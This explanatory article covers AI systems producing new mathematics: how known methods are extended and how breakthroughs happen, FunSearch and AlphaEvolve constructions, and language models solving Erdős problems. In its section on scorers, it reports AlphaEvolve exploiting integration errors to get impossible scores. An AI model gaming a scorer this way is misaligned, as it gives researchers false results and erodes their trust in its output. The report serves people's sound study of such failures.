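# New mathematics from AI: extending known methods and making conceptual breakthroughs

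## What it means to extend known methods and what it means to break through

Some new theorems extend known methods. Their ingredients were all in the literature already, and the new work develops them further or combines them in a new way. Others are conceptual breakthroughs, which depend on an object, definition or technique that was not in the earlier literature. Mathematicians have long argued over which description fits a given result, and they now have the same argument about AI systems' proofs of statements that people had been unable to settle.

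Some mathematicians care more about whether AI produces new ideas than about how many problems it solves. *陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子* (梦晨, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, urged AI companies to compete to announce new insights instead of solutions. Tao worried that a problem that has inspired good mathematics for generations could end up as material for a viral post about a benchmark, leaving no new questions to work on.

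### Proofs, open problems and counterexamples

A proof is a chain of logical steps that leads from axioms and earlier theorems to a new statement and covers every case. For example, 3, 5, 7 is a triple of primes (whole numbers above 1 with no factors but 1 and themselves) of the form n, n+2, n+4. A search finds no other such triple, but it cannot rule one out, because there are infinitely many numbers to check. A proof can rule it out by using remainders. The three numbers always leave different remainders when divided by 3, so one of them is a multiple of 3. The only prime multiple of 3 is 3 itself, so the triple must contain 3, and since 1 is not prime, it must be 3, 5, 7.

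An open problem is a precisely stated question with no published answer. A famous example is the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. According to Granville (2014), *Primes in intervals of bounded length*, twin primes first appear clearly in the literature in an 1849 paper by Alphonse de Polignac. Nobody had proved the conjecture as of early September 2026. Other questions are open only because nobody has looked for an answer, and a specialist could settle some of them in an afternoon.

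A counterexample is a single object that shows a general claim to be false. In his paper, de Polignac also guessed that every odd number is the sum of a prime and a power of two, but 127 is a counterexample. Subtracting 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 from it gives 126, 125, 123, 119, 111, 95 and 63, none of which is prime. The check takes a minute and explains very little. Patient search can be enough to find a counterexample, but when nobody knows where to look, finding one can take a new idea, just as a proof can.

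### How AI systems write proofs, and how Lean checks them

A language model is an AI system that learns from a very large body of writing, including mathematical papers, to predict the next piece of a text. Its developers then train it further on problems. The model writes out long attempts, an automatic check or another model grades them, and the training makes the kind of working that led to good answers more likely. Given an open problem, the model writes a proof one small piece of text at a time, usually after long working with many false starts. This process doesn't guarantee that the proof is right, so developers run many attempts and use further copies of the model to look for errors. Some run the model as an agent, which works in many steps with tools such as a programming language or a literature search, alone or with copies of itself. The result is an ordinary mathematical text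 that somebody still has to check.

In program search, the language model writes programs instead of proofs, and people first supply a rule for scoring them. If the aim is to pack as many circles of a fixed size as possible into a square, the scorer runs each program, rejects the arrangement it prints if any circles overlap, and otherwise counts the circles. The model receives a few of the best programs so far and writes variations on them, the scorer ranks the variations, and the loop repeats, often many thousands of times. Bad suggestions do little harm because the scorer throws them out. The method needs candidates that a machine can score, so it suits the search for record constructions and counterexamples, but it doesn't prove that nothing better exists.

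Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. In Lean, the statement of a theorem is a type, like "integer" or "list of words" in other languages, and a proof is an expression of that type. A small program called the kernel checks that the expression has that type. Readers then need to trust the kernel and the axioms, but not the person or model that wrote the proof.

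A Lean check does not guarantee that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and a proof may take other results as assumptions. MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* lists two Lean proofs, for papers dated 30 August and 3 September 2026, that both assumed estimates from analytic number theory and left a numerical part to separate programs, so neither proved the whole theorem in Lean. The check also does not measure novelty, since Lean accepts a correct proof whether it contains a new idea or only borrowed steps.

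### Zhang: an existing method pushed further

Primes become rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number x, the average gap between neighbouring primes is about the natural logarithm of x. Until 2013, nobody could rule out that all gaps eventually exceed any given bound. That year Yitang Zhang, a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire who was unknown to experts in the field, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart.

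The method was eight years old. Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım, whose work number theorists call GPY, start from a fixed pattern of shifts $h_1 < \dots < h_k$, chosen so that no prime blocks the pattern in the way that 3 blocks n, n+2, n+4. They attach to every number n a weight $\nu(n) \ge 0$, designed to be large when the numbers $n+h_1, \dots, n+h_k$ have few small factors. Then they study the sum

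$$\sum_{x \le n \le 2x} \nu(n)\,\bigl(\text{number of primes among } n+h_1,\dots,n+h_k \;-\; 1\bigr).$$

If the sum is positive, at least one n has two or more primes among its shifts, and those primes are at most $h_k - h_1$ apart. If the sum is positive for every large x, there are infinitely many such pairs.

Evaluating the sum requires knowing how evenly the primes are spread over remainders. Primes leave remainders 1, 2, 3 and 4 on division by 5 about equally often, and the method needs this evenness, on average, for all divisors up to some power $x^\theta$. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem of the 1960s establishes this for θ up to 1/2. GPY showed that any θ even slightly above 1/2 would give bounded gaps. They wrote that their own theorem seemed "within a hair's breadth" of that result, a sentence that stuck with Zhang, according to Quanta Magazine's *Unheralded Mathematician Bridges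 the Prime Gap* (2013).

In the 1980s Enrico Bombieri, John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec had already got past 1/2, reaching 4/7, for a modified notion of evenness. *New equidistribution estimates of Zhang type* (2014), by the Polymath project, an online collaboration of mathematicians, explains that their estimates restricted the remainders in a way that GPY's method could not accommodate. After 2005 the leading experts tried to combine these estimates with GPY's method and failed. Zhang changed the sieve to use only divisors without large prime factors, which made it slightly weaker but far more flexible, and then proved evenness beyond 1/2 for those divisors.

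Even the change to the sieve had a precedent. *Bounded prime gaps in short intervals* (Andersson, 2013) points out that Yoichi Motohashi and Pintz had already seen that a restricted version would be enough, but could not prove the estimate it required, which Zhang did. Quanta Magazine concluded that Zhang had applied existing methods with great perseverance and had no radically new approach. By the definitions above, the theorem is mostly an extension of known methods, though it depends on one hard new estimate.

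### Cohen: a new technique

In 1878 Georg Cantor proposed the continuum hypothesis, that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. David Hilbert put it first on his list of problems in 1900. In the late 1930s Kurt Gödel showed that it cannot be disproved from the standard axioms of set theory. He built, inside any universe of sets, a smaller universe in which the hypothesis holds. To show that it cannot be proved from those axioms either, mathematicians needed a universe in which it fails, and nobody knew how to build one.

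Paul Cohen, whose doctoral thesis was on trigonometric series, found a way in 1963. His technique, forcing, starts from a model M, a collection of sets in which the axioms hold, and adds a new set G. Adding an arbitrary set could make the axioms fail. Cohen therefore described G through conditions, each of which fixes only finitely many facts about it ("the third digit is 1, the eighth is 0"). He also required G to be generic, which roughly means that it has no special feature that someone inside M could rule out by extending any given condition.

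As a result, every statement that is true in the enlarged model follows from some finite condition, which is said to "force" it, and one can work out inside M which conditions force which statements without having G. This let Cohen control what would be true in the enlarged model. He added a huge number of new real numbers, checked that infinite sizes that were different in M stayed different, and so obtained a model with an infinite size strictly between that of the whole numbers and that of the reals.

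Forcing is one of the clearest conceptual breakthroughs in modern mathematics. It introduced the generic set and the forcing relation, new objects that a sharper version of Gödel's construction would not have produced. Other logicians quickly took up the technique, and it became the standard way to show that the axioms of set theory leave a question undecided. It has since been used in computability theory and model theory.

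### Wiles: in between

Pierre de Fermat wrote around 1637 that the equation $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed the proof, but other people found much of the route to it. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey drew attention to the elliptic curve $y^2 = x(x-a^\ell)(x+b^\ell)$ that a solution with a prime exponent ℓ would produce. The curve's properties would be so strange that it should not be modular, meaning it should not correspond to any of the highly symmetric functions called modular forms. Jean-Pierre Serre worked out what was missing from the argument, and Ken Ribet proved it. But Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura had conjectured in the 1950s that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. Proving this, even just for the class that would include Frey's curve, would therefore prove Fermat's claim. Almost all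 mathematicians thought such a proof was beyond the knowledge of the time.

Wiles worked with Galois representations, which record how the symmetries of algebraic numbers act on the points of a curve. He began with a coarse version of the curve's representation that was already known to come from a modular form. He then compared a deformation ring, which encodes every admissible refinement of the coarse version, with a Hecke algebra, which encodes only the refinements that come from modular forms. If the two coincide, every admissible refinement comes from a modular form, including the curve's own representation.

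Both structures were already in the literature, but nobody had published a way to prove them equal. Wiles announced his proof in June 1993. An error came to light that September, and he repaired it a year later with Richard Taylor's help, partly by returning to an approach he had dropped. By 2001 Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Fred Diamond and Taylor had extended the technique to all elliptic curves over the rationals. Wiles took the plan and many of the components from earlier work and added a tool that others went on to use.

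### Boden's and Gowers's classifications

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) distinguishes combinational, exploratory and transformational creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within an accepted style of thinking. Transformational creativity changes the rules of that style. Friedrich von Kekulé did this when he dropped the rule that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms and proposed that benzene is a ring, which made a whole branch of chemistry conceivable.

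Extending known methods covers roughly what Boden calls combination and exploration, and a conceptual breakthrough is close to what she calls transformation. She does not rank the three by difficulty. She writes that most of what eminent scientists do is exploration, and that even Crick and Watson spent most of their time that way. She also thought combination was the hardest of the three for computers, because generating combinations is trivial but recognising the few valuable ones takes extensive knowledge.

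Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. This distinction matters in practice in mathematics, because a proof can surprise its author even though it was already published in a forgotten journal.

Timothy Gowers, in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, an essay from about 2000, divides mathematicians by their aims. Theory-builders see solving problems as a way to understand mathematics better, while problem-solvers see understanding mathematics as a way to get better at solving problems. His example of a theory-builder is Michael Atiyah, who said that he practically never began with a goal other than understanding. His example of a problem-solver is Paul Erdős, who left behind an enormous number of questions and is less known for theories.

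One might expect problem-solvers to extend methods and theory-builders to supply the new concepts. Gowers's main example runs the other way. Let R(k) be the smallest number of points such that, however one colours the links between them red or blue, some k of the points have all their links in one colour. Erdős proved that R(k) is at least $2^{k/2}$ by colouring every link with the toss of a coin. Among N points, the expected number of one-coloured groups of size k is

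$$\binom{N}{k}\, 2^{\,1-k(k-1)/2},$$

which is less than 1 when N is $2^{k/2}$. Some colouring must therefore contain no such group at all. The argument is short and easy, and it did not settle a long-standing question. It is famous, Gowers writes, because it brought probability into combinatorics, where it made a whole class of problems almost trivial for anyone who knew the trick.

The mathematician Michael Harris doubts the division between solving problems and building theories. Cook's *Problem solvers and theory builders* quotes his argument that problems guide the growth of theories, and that even Alexander Grothendieck and Robert Langlands, among the most ambitious theory-builders, developed their theories to address specific problems with ancient roots.

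### Why the line is hard to draw

Anyone can describe any finished proof as a combination of older steps. This is literally true in a formal system such as Lean, where every proof comes down to a fixed set of rules. It is also true, more loosely, of the best examples of breakthroughs. Cohen's first version of forcing imitated the layers of Gödel's construction, and logicians had been building sets out of finite approximations in the 1950s. Dana Scott and Robert Solovay later saw that forcing didn't need the layers. Boden faces the same difficulty, because any change of rule, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before. A judge must still decide whether the change was superficial or fundamental.

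Experts who agree on the facts about prime gaps describe the advances differently. *Lectures on Applied ℓ-adic Cohomology* (2017) calls GPY's work a "conceptual breakthrough" and credits Zhang with a "groundbreaking insight". *Levels of Distribution and the Affine Sieve* (2014) calls Zhang's proof a "technical tour-de-force" that completed a programme Goldston began in 1992. The Polymath project used "conceptual breakthrough" for the next advance, by James Maynard.

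The deeper trouble, as Maynard's step shows, is that nobody knows what a problem needs until someone has solved it, and sometimes not even then. GPY had proved that evenness beyond 1/2 would be enough. Specialists spent years trying to get it, and Zhang's success seemed to confirm that it was needed. The Polymath project refined Zhang's argument and lowered the bound from 70 million to 4,680. Then, in November 2013, Maynard lowered it to 600 using no evenness result stronger than the old Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, so Zhang's difficult estimate was sufficient for bounded gaps but not necessary. Maynard gained the freedom he needed by making the weights depend on the divisors of each shifted number separately. Tao had the same idea independently.

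Zhang's theorem remained useful, however. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Yitang Zhang's Spectacular Mathematical Journey*, Peter Sarnak, a number theorist at the institute, called Maynard's proof "another shock" but still expected Zhang's theorem to have many other uses. For groups of three or more primes, the best bounds rely on estimates like Zhang's. For pairs, the Polymath project reached 246 in 2014 without them, because the restriction on divisors weakened the bound more than the extra evenness improved it. That bound remained the best until August 2026, when *Bounded gaps between primes* (Stadlmann, 2026) reached 240 by combining the older theorem with newer estimates related to Zhang's.

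### Four questions to ask of a result

Because the label depends so much on who applies it and when, it helps to split the judgement into smaller questions whose answers readers can look up.

1. Were the ingredients in print? This takes a search of the literature, obscure corners included. Readers who knew only GPY would have credited Zhang with a change to the sieve that Motohashi and Pintz had already described.

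2. What had experts said beforehand that the problem needed? Only statements from before the solution count, because afterwards everything looks natural. They also differ in weight. Wilkinson (2015), in *Solving an Unsolvable Math Problem*, quotes Goldston on bounded gaps: "I thought it was impossible." That was a mood, if an informed one. Granville's statement that the twin prime conjecture needs new ideas rests on a calculation, since the existing techniques, pushed to their limits, would stop at a gap of 12 or arguably 6. Gowers gave a reason of a similar sort when he predicted that any real improvement on the upper bound for R(k), then about $4^k$, was almost bound to bring a major new technique: the known proof looks only at the surroundings of a few points, and no model existed for an argument about the whole network. Marcelo Campos, Simon Griffiths, Robert Morris and Julian Sahasrabudhe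 found such an improvement in 2023, and it did take a new algorithm.

3. Did the proof introduce something that others now use? Forcing and Wiles's comparison of rings pass easily. For a recent result the honest answer is often that it is too early to say. Mathematicians speak of digestion, the work of turning a correct but opaque proof into one that people understand, and a new idea may become visible only when that work is done.

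4. What did people contribute? For an AI result, human direction includes the choice of problem, the plan, any hints, the scoring rule, the selection among outputs and the checking. The question applies to human results as well. GPY told Zhang exactly which inequality to improve, and Frey, Serre and Ribet told Wiles which conjecture would be enough. A system that receives a target that precise has a different task from one that receives only the bare problem.

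## Program search: cap sets and other constructions found by FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Language models produced their first results on established open problems in mathematics through program search. Google DeepMind published the two best-known systems, FunSearch in December 2023 and its successor AlphaEvolve in May 2025.

### The cap set problem

Scientific American introduced FunSearch using the card game Set. Each card has four features (shape, colour, shading and number of symbols), and each feature takes one of three values. Players look for three cards that are either all alike or all different in each feature. The mathematical problem is to find the largest number of cards that can lie on the table with no such triple among them. If each card is written as a string of four digits chosen from 0, 1 and 2, three cards form a triple exactly when their digits in every position add up to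 a multiple of 3.

A cap set in dimension n is a collection of strings of n such digits that contains no triple of this kind. In dimension 2, the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set of size 4. Adding any of the other five strings would complete a triple. For example, 22 does so with 00 and 11, and 02 does so with 00 and 01. The maximum size is 4 in dimension 2 and 20 in dimension 4, which is the case of the card game.

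Mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to dimension 6, where it is 112. Dimension 8 has 6,561 strings and around $3^{1600}$ possible collections of them, so nobody can check them all. The record there was 496, found by a complicated way of combining cap sets of lower dimension.

### FunSearch's loop

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied FunSearch to the problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. They wrote a scorer, which checks that a collection is a cap set and returns its size, and a skeleton, the fixed part of the program. The skeleton calls a function named "priority" to give every string a number, then sorts the strings by that number. It goes down the list, adding each string that does not complete a triple with those already added. Any priority function therefore produces a valid cap set, and better functions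 produce larger sets. The search changes only this function, starting from a version that gave every string the priority zero.

Each round then runs as follows.

1. The system draws two earlier priority functions from its store, favouring high scores and short code. It pastes them into a prompt as version 0 and version 1, with the worse one first, and adds the opening line of a version 2.
2. The language model writes version 2. The model was Codey, which Google had trained on a large body of code but not on this problem.
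3. The scorer runs the new program in several dimensions and combines the results into one score. It throws out programs that crash, take too long or return something invalid.
4. The surviving program goes into the store. The store consists of separate populations, called islands, and every so often the system wipes out the worst half of them and restarts each from a copy of a good program on a surviving island. This keeps one early success from crowding out everything else.

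The results took about a million programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe the model made little use of the problem's context. They describe it as a source of varied, valid programs with an occasional interesting idea, and credit selection with turning small improvements into a discovery.

FunSearch equalled the records in dimensions 3 to 7. In dimension 8 it found a cap set of size 512.

### What people learned from the programs

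The program that produced the 512 strings is a few dozen lines of bonuses and penalties. The researchers noticed that many of the bonuses depend on whether a digit equals the digit in the mirrored position, counted from the other end, a match they called a reflection. Using reflections, they rewrote the set by hand as four blocks of 128 strings. Each block is described by the positions of its zeros, and three of the blocks also by how many reflections their strings have. Some properties of this construction closely resemble those of the Hill cap, the optimal 112-string cap set in dimension 6, which Raymond Hill described in 1973.

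The researchers also worked on how fast cap sets can grow with the dimension. If $c_n$ is the largest size in dimension n, the capacity is

$$C = \sup_n \, c_n^{1/n}.$$

Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved in 2017 that C is at most 2.756, and by 2022 the best lower bound was 2.2180. The new set does not improve the lower bound, since it gives only $512^{1/8}$, or about 2.181. Better lower bounds come from what Yves Edel called admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into very large ones. FunSearch found a new recipe of length 12, which raised the lower bound to 2.2184.

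The researchers read that program and saw that it treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. They checked the set and found that rotating the positions within any one group left it unchanged, a symmetry nobody had built into the search. They then had FunSearch look only for sets with this kind of symmetry. The smaller search space let it reach lengths 15 and 24, which raised the bound to 2.2194 and then to 2.2202. About four fifths of the total gain came after the researchers narrowed the search in this way.

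### AlphaEvolve's results

AlphaEvolve runs the same kind of loop as FunSearch, with stronger models and larger programs. FunSearch changed one function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite a whole file of several hundred lines. It needs thousands of model calls, compared with millions for FunSearch, and a single evaluation may take hours on many machines.

For most constructions, AlphaEvolve's users also had it write programs that search for an object instead of building it directly. In this search mode, each program receives the best object found so far and a fixed amount of time, such as 1,000 seconds, and is scored on the quality of the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model can then lead to millions of fast trials.

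Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them, beat it on about 20%, and fell short on the rest. Many of the matched constructions are probably already optimal.

In November 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and colleagues) reported a larger trial of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from the literature, some already solved. AlphaEvolve matched or nearly matched the best known results in most cases, improved several and fell short on others, which the paper also reports. In both trials, people chose problems whose solutions they could score, so the percentages do not measure success on open problems in general.

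The improvements differ greatly in size. The kissing number is the largest number of unit balls that can touch a central unit ball without overlapping, which is 12 in three dimensions. In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known arrangement from 592 balls to 593, while the best upper bound is 868. On a problem of Erdős about the overlap between two sets of numbers, it lowered an upper bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

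Other gains were larger but came in steps. One problem is to find how closely the convolution of a non-negative function with itself can resemble a flat-topped box, on a scale where a perfect box scores 1. The record was 0.88922. A quick AlphaEvolve run reached 0.8962, and then Boyer and Li independently reached 0.901564 with gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the function in a direction that raises the score. After seeing this result, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve run longer. Within a few hours its programs were using gradient methods too, and it eventually reached 0.961.

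Such records are easy to beat. Wesley (2026), in *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, reports that a group of AI agents without a central coordinator worked on 12 of AlphaEvolve's problems and two others. The agents found 604 balls in dimension 11 and a substantially better lower bound for the overlap problem. Anthropic's model Claude also beat a record for elliptic curves in a matter of days, as Bischoff reported in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*.

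### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's most publicised find concerns matrix multiplication. The school method multiplies two 2×2 matrices with 8 multiplications of numbers, and in 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to do it with 7. A scheme for 4×4 matrices with r multiplications has the form

$$AB = \sum_{s=1}^{r} L_s(A)\, R_s(B)\, P_s,$$

where $L_s(A)$ is a weighted sum of the entries of A, $R_s(B)$ is a weighted sum of the entries of B, and $P_s$ is a fixed 4×4 table of coefficients. Each term costs one multiplication. Additions and multiplications by fixed constants count as free.

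Strassen's formula always keeps entries of A to the left of entries of B in its products, so the entries can themselves be matrices. Two 4×4 matrices can therefore be multiplied by splitting each into four 2×2 blocks and using the formula again for each product of blocks, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a scheme that takes 48, using complex numbers as coefficients.

Two earlier results look as good or better, and both have a catch. AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system from 2022, learned to search for such schemes as if it were playing a game, without a language model. It found one with 47 multiplications, but it works only in characteristic 2, the arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. The other dates from 1968. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a mathematical software forum, objects that Shmuel Winograd's method already multiplied 4×4 matrices of numbers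 with 48 multiplications. It rests on the identity

$$a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 = (a_1+b_2)(a_2+b_1) - a_1a_2 - b_1b_2.$$

The two subtracted products involve only one matrix each, so they can be computed once for a whole row or column. Each of the 16 entries of the answer needs 2 products of its own, and there are 8 reusable products for the rows of A and 8 for the columns of B, for a total of 48. But the identity requires $a_2b_2 = b_2a_2$, which holds for numbers but not generally for matrices, so Winograd's method can't be applied recursively. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such shortcuts exist.

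Repeating the 48-term scheme gives a general method. One cuts an n×n matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks, multiplies blocks 48 times, and treats each block in the same way. If $n = 4^k$, the method takes $48^k$ multiplications, and

$$48^k = n^{\log_4 48}, \qquad \log_4 48 = 2 + \log_4 3 \approx 2.7925.$$

Strassen's scheme gives an exponent of about 2.807. For matrices of size 1,024, the new 48-term scheme saves about 10% of the multiplications. Other methods had long since lowered the exponent to about 2.37, which a 4×4 scheme could match only with 26 or fewer multiplications. The 48-term scheme is therefore a record for 4×4 matrices but has little bearing on very large ones. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof in November 2026 that the exact exponent is 9/4.

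AlphaEvolve found the construction by improving a search program. Novikov and colleagues gave it a standard program that adjusts coefficients by gradient descent. The scorer recorded the smallest number of terms each program reached and how often it got there from random starts. Over 15 changes, the system added noise to the updates, penalties that push coefficients towards whole and half numbers, and a schedule that tightens and relaxes the limits on their size. Novikov and colleagues call several of these ideas original. They closely resemble standard machine-learning techniques, though nobody had applied this combination to the problem with the same success.

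Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, note that a result similar to AlphaEvolve's had already been announced, but with a scheme that requires complex numbers. AlphaEvolve's scheme can be rewritten without them. In June 2025, Dumas and Pernet (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, found a change of coordinates that gives it rational coefficients. The 2026 version is also more accurate on a computer that rounds its numbers.

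The best known number of multiplications is still 48, according to University of Lille's online catalogue entry *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, and Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists 47 as unsolved. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, thinks 48 is unlikely to be the minimum, but warns that someone might reach 47 through more computing power alone, without mathematical insight. Agarwal (2026), in *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition*, proved that shortening one known 48-term scheme would require replacing at least 13 of its terms.

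### Why the scorer matters, and what a score leaves out

Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that FunSearch needs a fast scorer, a score that shows how much a program has improved, and a skeleton with one part left to change. The cap set problem meets all three conditions, but theorem proving fails the second because it is unclear how to give a half-finished proof a useful score.

A mathematician still has to translate the question into a score, and the choice of score affects what the search finds. For kissing numbers, Georgiev and colleagues placed a fixed number of balls around the centre and added a penalty for each overlap, with larger penalties for deeper overlaps. The score could then reflect progress even when the arrangement was still invalid. If the total penalty fell below about $10^{-20}$, a simple theorem guaranteed that an exact arrangement existed nearby.

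A program search can exploit flaws in the way its candidates are scored. In the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues attempted, they let AlphaEvolve propose arbitrary functions and computed the score by numerical integration. The system always ended up with highly irregular functions that got impossible scores by exploiting integration errors. They would now allow only step functions with steps of fixed width. According to Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, which describes AlphaEvolve's use in complexity theory, a mathematical result found by AI needs either a proof that a computer can check or certification by an expert.

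Estimates of how much human work AlphaEvolve requires differ. Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and revising the reward until the system produced valid solutions. Both could be right if people can write a first scorer quickly but need much longer to work out what it should measure.

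Hints from experts matter as much as the scorer. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to some n, and the aim is to cover a long range with few numbers. Without expert hints, AlphaEvolve could not beat the record constant of 2.6571. After people gave it code for a classical construction, Singer difference sets, it lowered the constant to 2.6390. In another test, Georgiev and colleagues told it only that a better construction was possible and how large it would be, and that was enough for it to find constructions it had missed.

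The cap set of 512 strings may not be the largest in its dimension, because a search cannot prove that nothing better exists. To prove their upper bound on the capacity, Ellenberg and Gijswijt needed an argument that applied to every cap set.

A high score also doesn't explain why an object is good. FunSearch's cap set programs were short enough to read because the program itself built the set. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, the winning program shows little beyond how the computer searched for the object. The function that scored 0.961 consists of 50,000 irregular steps, and Georgiev and colleagues found it hard even to plot.

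### Whether these finds contain new ideas

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve excels at constructions already "within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had taken the time to find, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insight. If so, its finds are extensions of known methods in the sense used above. The best tests of this assessment are cases where people or other AI systems generalized a program's output.

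Kakeya sets are one such case. Here a point is a list of d remainders modulo a prime p, and a Kakeya set must contain a full line in every direction. How small can it be? Georgiev and colleagues scored each program on many primes at once, which pushed the search towards a single recipe for all of them. In three dimensions it found a set of size

$$\tfrac14 p^3 + \tfrac78 p^2 - \tfrac18$$

for every prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. The first two terms agree with the best published construction, and only the smaller remaining term is better. Deep Think, a Google system that reasons in ordinary mathematical language, proved a formula for the size, and AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, formalised the argument.

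In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, which explained an otherwise strange-looking error term. The proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so people checked it by hand. They also compared the set with the literature. Outside a three-dimensional slice, it matched a published construction after a trivial change of variables, and inside the slice it was fairly similar. Nobody had given AlphaEvolve that paper, though the construction may have been in its language models' training data.

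For Nikodym sets, which are closely related to Kakeya sets, AlphaEvolve provided a starting point that people improved and generalised. A set is Nikodym if every point x in the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve's first three-dimensional construction used complicated surfaces that Deep Think could not easily analyse. People replaced them with simpler surfaces and added a probabilistic argument, which gave a better construction than any previously known in every fixed dimension from three upwards. Tao worked out the details in a separate paper.

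The symmetry in FunSearch's admissible sets comes closest to being a new idea from the program. It was in the code before anyone had thought of it, and people could use it as soon as they saw it, so the claim that program search yields no new ideas is a little too strong. But the symmetry narrowed a search within Edel's framework, which was almost twenty years old by then, and combinatorialists have long looked for symmetric solutions. It is unlike the generic sets that Cohen had to invent.

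The agents in Wesley's study found a new infinite family of Kakeya sets and also wrote theorems and analyses of how their constructions work, which people did in the other cases. They could run experiments, read one another's papers and choose their own directions, which a program search with a fixed scorer does not allow.

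## Erdős's problem list and the cycle double cover conjecture

Most open problems require a proof, which program search does not provide. In late 2025, language models began to settle such problems by writing proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Many of the early cases came from a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős.

### Thomas Bloom's database

Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and scattered problems through them and his letters, often with a cash prize. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved, so in 2023 he put a couple of hundred of them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he hoped that modern techniques would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of hard ones. By the end of October 2025 the list had 1,105 entries,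 685 of them labelled "open". They ranged from curiosities to central questions such as the unit distance conjecture.

On Erdős's problem list, "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and failed to find one, as Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). A problem can therefore be labeled open even if nobody has tried to solve it.

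Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, came across problem 339 in October 2025 and thought it looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a published solution. He and Sellke, who works at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find old solutions to nine other problems and partial results on about ten more. In Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology explains that such solutions get lost because most Erdős problems have no wider consequences, so a solution is rarely worth sending to a journal and later papers rarely cite it. Some solutions never mention Erdős.

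Problem 333, on sums of sets of whole numbers, shows how easily people can mistake an overlooked solution for a new one. Early on Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a proof that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from a language model. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any human had. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, his second of this kind, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly.

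### Google DeepMind's run on 700 problems

Earlier that month, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, had tried all 700 problems then labelled "open". They used Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Deep Think that writes a proof in ordinary language, checks it and revises it. Mathematicians graded the 212 answers that passed Aletheia's own check. Twelve were too ambiguous to mark, 137 were wrong and 63 were logically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant. The other 50 were valid proofs of a misreading, often a trivial one, because a term such as "convolution" has more than one standard meaning.

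Four of the 13 were apparently new solutions, and the other nine were already in the literature. The first version of the study counted five as new and eight as already published, and at one stage the team believed that nine were new. The count fell because people kept finding earlier solutions, not errors in the proofs. Feng and colleagues write that searching for earlier solutions took them longer than any other step. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered Problem 1089, though the paper's authors seem not to have known that it was one of Erdős's problems. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

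In some of these cases Aletheia produced its own proof, and people later found the older one. The team read the logs and saw no sign of copying, but could not rule out that the model had learned the argument in training. They call this danger "subconscious plagiarism" and note that formal checking cannot detect it.

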